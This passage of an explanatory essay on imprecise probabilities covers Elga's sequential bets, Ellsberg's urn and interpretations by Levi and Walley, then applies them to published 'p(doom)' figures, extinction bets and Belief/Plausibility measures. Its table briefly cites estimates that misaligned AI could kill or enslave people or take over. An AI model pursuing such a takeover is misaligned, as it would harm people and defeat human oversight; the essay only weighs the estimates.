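- If she has refused the dry bet, taking the rain bet has a worst-case expectation of −7.5, while refusing it has one of 0. She will refuse it.
- Her first decision is therefore really between a sure $5 and nothing, so she takes the dry bet.

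Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, likewise objects that Elga's calculations leave out the payoffs from the person's other decision. In the errata, Elga concedes that his argument doesn't defeat the rule, but points out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

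In White's coin case, a ticket on heads at 0.45 has an expected gain of 0.05 while the writing is covered. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would refuse that ticket after seeing the writing, so they would pay up to 0.05 to keep the writing covered. The worst-case rule therefore secures the $5 in Elga's case but has a cost in cases like White's.

Mahtani thinks looking ahead fails for a different reason, which is that people with ranges can't predict what they will do. Someone who glimpses a large jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150 might say yes, but could easily have said no. According to Mahtani, bets inside the gap are similar, and someone might buy a ticket at ten o'clock and refuse the same ticket at five past. If Sally can't tell whether she would take the rain bet, she can't treat the dry bet as the first half of a sure gain.

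The more permissive rules face this problem even if Sally never wavers. After she takes the dry bet, that bet alone has an expected value between −5 and 12.5, so neither maximality nor E-admissibility requires her to swap it for a sure $5. Mahtani concludes that plans and sequences remain serious options, since they could explain why someone who normally wavers doesn't refuse both bets. But Elga's objections to them still need an answer. Requiring exact numbers also has a drawback, since almost everyone wavers over some bets and would count as irrational in the everyday sense.

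Mahtani's objection convincingly describes how people behave, but it does not show that they must behave that way. Mahtani allows that someone could decide in advance how to act whenever their evidence and preferences leave a choice open. The worst-case rule could be such a policy.

Others deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi accepts that imprecise probabilities can permit it, and sees no obligation to use the same probability distribution in two separate decisions. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend rules that permit it. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, they add that Elga's argument would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Elga admits to having no further argument for the premise that refusing both is irrational, and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. The premise is hard to resist when the bets are minutes apart and Sally knows about both.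 It is weaker when the decisions are far apart, and Moss argues that a person can then change their mind between them.

If Sally refuses both bets, she gives up at most a possible gain. Schervish and colleagues prove that under all three decision rules, no combination of bets that a person must prefer to doing nothing can produce a sure loss. Accepting bets inside the gap can produce one. Sally's range of 0.10 to 0.80 for rain implies 0.20 to 0.90 for dry weather. If she may bet as she likes inside these ranges, she could buy a rain ticket at 0.60 and then a dry ticket at 0.60, paying 1.20 to get back 1. Smith's bettor avoids this by abstaining in the gap.

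### Ellsberg's urn

So far the comparison has favoured people with exact numbers, who never have to look ahead to avoid these traps. But some choices that many people find reasonable are impossible for them. Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles: 30 are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

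| Bet | Pays 1 if the marble is |
|---|---|
| I | red |
| II | blue |
| III | red or yellow |
| IV | blue or yellow |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No exact probabilities can explain this. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II means that r is greater than b, but preferring IV to III means that b + y is greater than r + y, and so that b is greater than r.

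With a range, the probability of red is 1/3 and that of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case expectation is 1/3 for bet I, 0 for bet II, 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV, so the worst-case rule favors I over II and IV over III, which are the popular choices. A best-case rule would favor II and III, a pattern that exact probabilities also can't explain. Maximality and E-admissibility allow every bet in both decisions, so they permit the popular pattern without predicting it.

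It is uncertain how much this supports ranges. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes the pattern as robust across many experiments but by no means universal, and cites later experiments in which it was rarer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people may bring to the urn a suspicion they learned in real life, where a person who offers a bet often knows something the other side doesn't.

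The popular preferences can also cost money if people judge the bets separately. Suppose someone holds II and III on the same draw. Together these pay 1 whatever the colour, and so do I and IV. If they pay 0.10 to exchange II for I and another 0.10 to exchange III for IV, they have spent 0.20 and still get 1. As with the 200 tickets, they can avoid the loss by valuing the bets together.

### Is there an exact number underneath?

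De Finetti and Savage agreed that nobody would actually accept every bet that exact probabilities require. In their view, a range describes our incomplete knowledge of a person's opinion, which the person may also know incompletely. They compared this to a triangle of which we know only the longest and shortest sides. If these are 6 and 5, the triangle has one definite area, but we know only that it is between 12 and about 13.6.

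Levi calls this kind of probability "imprecise" and contrasts it with "indeterminate" probability. A person with an imprecise probability is committed to one number but can't say exactly what it is. A person with an indeterminate probability may know their own mind, but regards several distributions as permissible because they have no good reason to rule any out. Walley held that scarce evidence should make beliefs indeterminate, and regarded this as the most important source of imprecision. According to Miranda, ranges in Walley's theory can come from a lack of preference or from difficulty in working out one's own probabilities.

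The distinction affects what people may choose. Suppose blue has a single, hidden probability in Ellsberg's urn. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that someone who settles on bet I has then decided that this probability is less than 1/3. Yellow must then be more probable than 1/3, which makes bet III better than bet IV. Only someone with an indeterminate probability for blue can make the popular choices, bets I and IV, without contradicting themselves.

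Levi considers two bets, one on an event and one against it, that each win 55 or lose 45. Someone offered only the bet on the event might prefer to do nothing, which makes sense if the event's probability is below 0.45. Offered only the bet against it, the same person might again prefer to do nothing, which makes sense if the probability is above 0.55. No single number can justify both refusals. Elga considers this behaviour irrational, but Levi expects it from someone whose probability is indeterminate. Elga's premise therefore already assumes that a rational person cannot have such a probability.

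De Finetti and Savage were also puzzled that Smith would avoid one exact number by introducing two. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an online essay against exact probabilities, grants that the boundaries of a set of distributions are partly arbitrary, but considers them less arbitrary than a single number. Walley's interpretation of the prices offers a better reply. He thought most models describe only part of a person's willingness to bet. A lower probability of 0.53 leaves open whether the person would also buy at 0.54. Someone unsure of the figure can say 0.50 instead, which only removes some commitments. A fair price doesn't allow this kind of caution, because lowering it from 0.63 to 0.60 commits the person to selling at 0.61.

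## Must anyone give a single probability of AI catastrophe?

AI researchers often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. The question reached the general public in September 2026, shortly after Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, posted that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10% (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but are not based on data.

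In October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In November Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave two figures in a lecture that Wilkins (2026) describes in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites some older estimates.

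| Who | What happens | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | Within ten years | One in three |
| Christiano | Misaligned AI kills or enslaves people, or otherwise ends normal life | Within a year | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast as they can | No date | About a coin flip |
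| Median superforecaster | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| A "concerned" group | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 25% |
| A "skeptical" group | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.1% |

Some of these are not single probabilities. Hubinger's "more than 10%" resembles a lower probability of 0.10 with no upper probability stated. Christiano's coin flip is a conditional probability, like the price of a bet that is void unless companies take the fastest route. Others give no figure. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, answers "Hard to say" and treats p(doom) as a made-up number.

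### Acting without a number

One argument for exact numbers is that people can compare them. "A serious risk" might mean 2% to one listener and 50% to another, and readers couldn't see the 250-fold difference between the two groups in the table if both had used words. But people can compare ranges too, and comparisons work only when the numbers refer to the same event over the same period. Most of the numbers in the table don't.

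Exact forecasts are also easy to score, and the best forecasters do much better than chance on geopolitical questions. That record is little help in judging a p(doom) because, as the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, there are no comparable predictions to check it against, and being well calibrated on elections doesn't show that someone's number for an unprecedented event is any good.

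The better argument is that people have to act anyway. Suppose a safety measure costs 2 and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected gain is 100p − 2, so the measure is worth buying when p is above 2%.

- With a range of 10% to 90%, the expected gain is between 8 and 88. The measure is worth buying at every probability in the range, and nobody needs to pick one.
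- With a range of 0.1% to 25%, which spans the estimates of the two groups, the expected gain is between −1.9 and 23. The range does not settle the question.

Someone with the second range still has to buy the measure or go without it. Under the worst-case rule they should buy it, because a sure cost of 2 is better than an expected loss of up to 25. Maximality and E-admissibility allow either choice. Whatever they do, we can infer at most that they treated the risk as above or below 2%.

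A series of decisions can show more than a single one. If someone pays 20 for one measure and turns down another that would avert the same loss for 5, they have spent 15 more than they needed to. They can avoid this by setting a maximum price, and someone who will pay up to 12, but no more, to avert a loss of 100 acts as if the risk were 12%. This puts some pressure on people to act as if they had an exact probability. But the maximum might come from a tight budget or a sense of duty rather than a belief about the risk.

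### An estimate that wanders

Some people say that their p(doom) moves between 10% and 25% from day to day, although they have learned nothing new. Suppose they treat each day's figure as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the catastrophe happens. (For the moment, assume that someone could collect on the ticket.)

1. On a day when their figure is 20%, a trader sells them a ticket for 0.20.
2. On a day when it is 15%, the trader buys the ticket back for 0.15.
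3. They have lost 0.05 and no longer have the ticket. If the trader had waited for the extremes, they would have lost 0.15.

The trader's profit is certain only if the estimate is certain to come back down. Someone who says "10% to 25%" may be describing how their estimate has moved in the past, without expecting the pattern to continue. It is a mistake to trade on swings that are predictable and unrelated to evidence, but not to change an estimate in response to news.

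One remedy is to report an average, but there are several to choose from. If a person's estimate is 25% on two gloomy days a week and 10% on the other five, the average over days is about 14%. Giving the two moods equal weight makes it 17.5%.

Another remedy, under Smith's scheme, is to buy at 10% and sell at 25%. Their mood then no longer causes any trades. Someone with a standing range of 10% to 90% is safe for the same reason. They might buy a ticket at 0.09, but a trader would have to pay them more than 0.90 to get it back. They stay safe even if the limits move a little. A person whose range shifts between 10–80% and 15–90% never pays more than 0.15 or sells for less than 0.80.

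This is a good reason not to trade on an estimate that keeps changing, but a weak reason to choose any particular range. A range of 0% to 100% is just as safe and gives no information about the risk.

### Who is on the other side of the bet?

People sometimes set different buying and selling prices for reasons other than weak evidence. Dealers in financial markets do this routinely, and tend to widen the gap just before a company reports its earnings, because the other trader may know something they don't.

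Suppose your probability for an event is exactly 0.30. Half of the people who might trade with you already know whether it will happen. They will buy a ticket from you if the event will happen and sell you one if it won't. The other half buy or sell at random.

- If the event is going to happen, three quarters of these people want to buy. Otherwise only a quarter do. An offer to buy is therefore three times as likely if the event is going to happen, and by Bayes's theorem it should raise your probability from 0.30 to about 0.56.
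- By the same reasoning, an offer to sell should lower it to 0.125.

You should therefore buy only below 0.125 and sell only above 0.56, even though your probability was exact before anyone made an offer. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a range for AI risk as a measure of how weak the evidence is. People at AI companies know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, so an outsider has reason to be wary of betting with them.

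Naming a single fair price doesn't remove the problem, since de Finetti's opponent also chooses which side to take. A better test is to imagine trading with a machine that buys or sells according to a coin toss. The toss carries no information about the event, so in the example your two prices would both return to 0.30. If someone's prices would still differ when trading with the machine, the gap must have another source, such as weak evidence or difficulty in weighing it.

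### Bets that nobody can collect

A bet on human extinction has a more basic flaw. A ticket that pays 1 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to its owner, because either it doesn't pay or nobody is left to collect. It should sell for about 0 whether people think extinction is impossible or nearly certain. A ticket that pays 1 if humanity survives should sell for about 1, apart from interest, since money is useful only if humanity survives. We therefore can't infer people's estimates of the risk from either price. De Finetti and Smith assumed that the payment has the same value whatever happens, which is false for extinction.

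One way around this is for the person who doubts the danger to pay first. Suppose the doubter gives a pessimist 100 today, and the pessimist repays 250 in ten years if humanity still exists. If the pessimist values money equally at both dates, the bet is a good deal for them when they think the chance of extinction is above 60%, because their expected repayment is then less than 100.

But the pessimist could also borrow from a bank. At 5% interest a year, a loan of 100 costs about 163 to repay after ten years, and the bank won't collect after an extinction either. A pessimist who can get the loan should prefer it to the bet, however worried they are. Similarly, a doubter who invested the 100 at 5% would have about 163 after ten years, and that money, like the 250 from the bet, is useful only if humanity survives. If they trust the pessimist to pay, they should prefer the bet even if they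 come to share the pessimist's fears.

The pessimist also has to spend the money in time to enjoy it. The terms of such a bet may therefore reflect access to credit and the wish to spend early more than the probability of extinction. Bets on smaller catastrophes are easier to settle, although a disaster could still change what money is worth. For extinction, it makes more sense to ask what someone would pay for a safety measure, as in the earlier example, because they pay now and nobody has to collect anything afterwards.

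### Why not give a best guess?

Even if nobody can bet on extinction, people who want an exact number can still argue that everyone has a best guess and should use it. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that it can be reasonable to suspend judgement instead. When someone asks whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, the answer may be none of these.

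The essay considers the claim that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Suppose one person gives this claim a probability of exactly 0.50, while another gives it a range of 0.45 to 0.65. Both learn that more people have signed an open letter calling for a pause, which they consider 1.1 times as likely if a pause would help than if it would not. The first person's probability rises to 0.52, so they now think a pause is more likely to help than not. The second person's range becomes 0.47 to 0.67, which still includes 0.50, so they still reach no verdict.

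The second person moved both ends of the range in response to the evidence, though critics might still call them stubborn. Three independent pieces of evidence this strong would lift the whole range above 0.50. The first person was ready to change sides over any evidence at all, which seems odd for a question this difficult.

Another objection is that a range can always be averaged into a single probability. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, you should act as if it were 20%. That is correct, but averaging requires weights for the possibilities, and people who suspend judgement deny that they have any good basis for choosing them.

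Neutral weights are also hard to find. Suppose someone with no idea of the risk gives the same weight to every factor of ten, so that a risk between 1% and 10% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%, and so on down. They have to choose a smallest probability to include, and their average depends on that choice. If they stop at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the average is about 0.43%. If they stop at 10⁻¹⁰, it is about 4.3%. The safety measure was worth buying above 2%, so they would refuse it in the first case and buy it in the second.

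Taking the midpoint has a similar problem. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, where the first has a probability of 0.2 to 0.8 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range of 0.02 to 0.72, with a midpoint of 0.37. Multiplying the midpoints of the two steps gives 0.25, so the answer depends on whether the midpoint is taken before or after multiplying.

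The ends of a range are partly arbitrary too, but this often makes no difference. Ranges of 8% to 92% and 10% to 90% support the safety measure equally, because both lie entirely above the 2% threshold. The exact ends matter only when they are close to that threshold. A more worrying objection is that this kind of decision depends only on the ends. Ranges of 0.1% to 25% and 1.9% to 90% both include the threshold, so neither settles whether to adopt the measure, although the second looks far more alarming. Anyone who shares that reaction has an opinion that the range doesn't capture, and may need to state a narrower range.

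A person can still name a single number when pressed, but that number need not be what they believe. If the risk alone doesn't decide what they should do, they can choose on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on the odds.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn suggests that policymakers ask how likely a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The brief explains the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

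- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know that one side in six has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- **Probability** might be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

The first two figures follow from what you know, but the third depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you instead treated each hidden side as equally likely to be blank or have a star, the probability would be 5/12.

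Belief and Plausibility behave like Smith's two prices. You could safely buy a ticket on a star for less than 1/6 and sell one for more than 4/6. Your Belief in a blank is 2/6, and 1 minus 2/6 is the Plausibility of a star. Smith's two prices are related in the same way. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, notes that Belief values of this kind, which mathematicians call a belief function, always form a coherent lower probability. Some coherent lower probabilities are not belief functions, so the theory of two prices covers more cases.

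Both authors use unreliable witnesses to show where the gap comes from. In Lohn's version, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives a Belief of 0.80 in his guilt and a Plausibility of 1, because if she is unreliable, her accusation is no evidence either way. To get an exact probability, you also need to know how likely he is to be guilty if she is unreliable. If that probability is 10%, the overall probability of guilt is 0.82, and if it is 50%, the overall probability is 0.90.

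Lohn applies this to the concerned group's estimate of 25%. One expert might mean that the evidence for catastrophe has a weight of 0.25 and the evidence against it 0.75, with no ignorance. Another might mean weights of 0.001 and 0.003, with the remaining 0.996 being ignorance. Lohn calculates probability as the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, which gives 25% in both cases, so someone who hears only that figure can't tell which expert gave it. Read as betting prices, the first expert's answer is exactly 25%, which clearly justifies the safety measure. The second's is a range of 0.1% to 99.7%, which leaves open whether the measure is justified.

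### Combining experts

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may not be lower and upper bounds on a probability when analysts combine conflicting opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn combines their opinions using two standard rules, Dempster's and Yager's. Both multiply the experts' weights, which produces some contradictory combinations, in which one expert is right that there will be a catastrophe and the other is right that there won't. Dempster's rule discards these combinations and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts them as ignorance.

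| What the rest of each expert's opinion means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule can combine 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats the experts as two independent sources of evidence, both pointing mostly against catastrophe. If the experts have simply read the same articles, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging instead, which gives about 17%.

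Walley shows that Dempster's rule can lead to a sure loss. For example, suppose a number between 1 and 10,000 has a 99% chance of coming from a fair lottery and a 1% chance of coming from some unknown process. Before seeing the number, you would pay almost 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 if it came from the lottery. Once you see it, Dempster's rule lowers your probability that it came from the lottery to just under 0.01, whatever the number is. Someone who knows that you follow the rule can sell you the ticket for almost 0.99, then buy it back for about 0.01. The same trick works on a wandering estimate, but here the fall in probability is guaranteed.

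The rule goes wrong by treating the unknown process as if it were certain to produce whichever number came up. Walley's own updating rule gives a range of about 0.01 to 1 for a fair lottery. This range is very wide, but it doesn't commit you to selling the ticket back at a loss.

So the problem is how analysts combine or update the figures, and a single expert's Belief and Plausibility can still serve as two prices. But experts may not be able to supply good figures. Lohn concedes that the strength of the evidence may be as hard to judge as the probability, and that policymakers should be sceptical of both.
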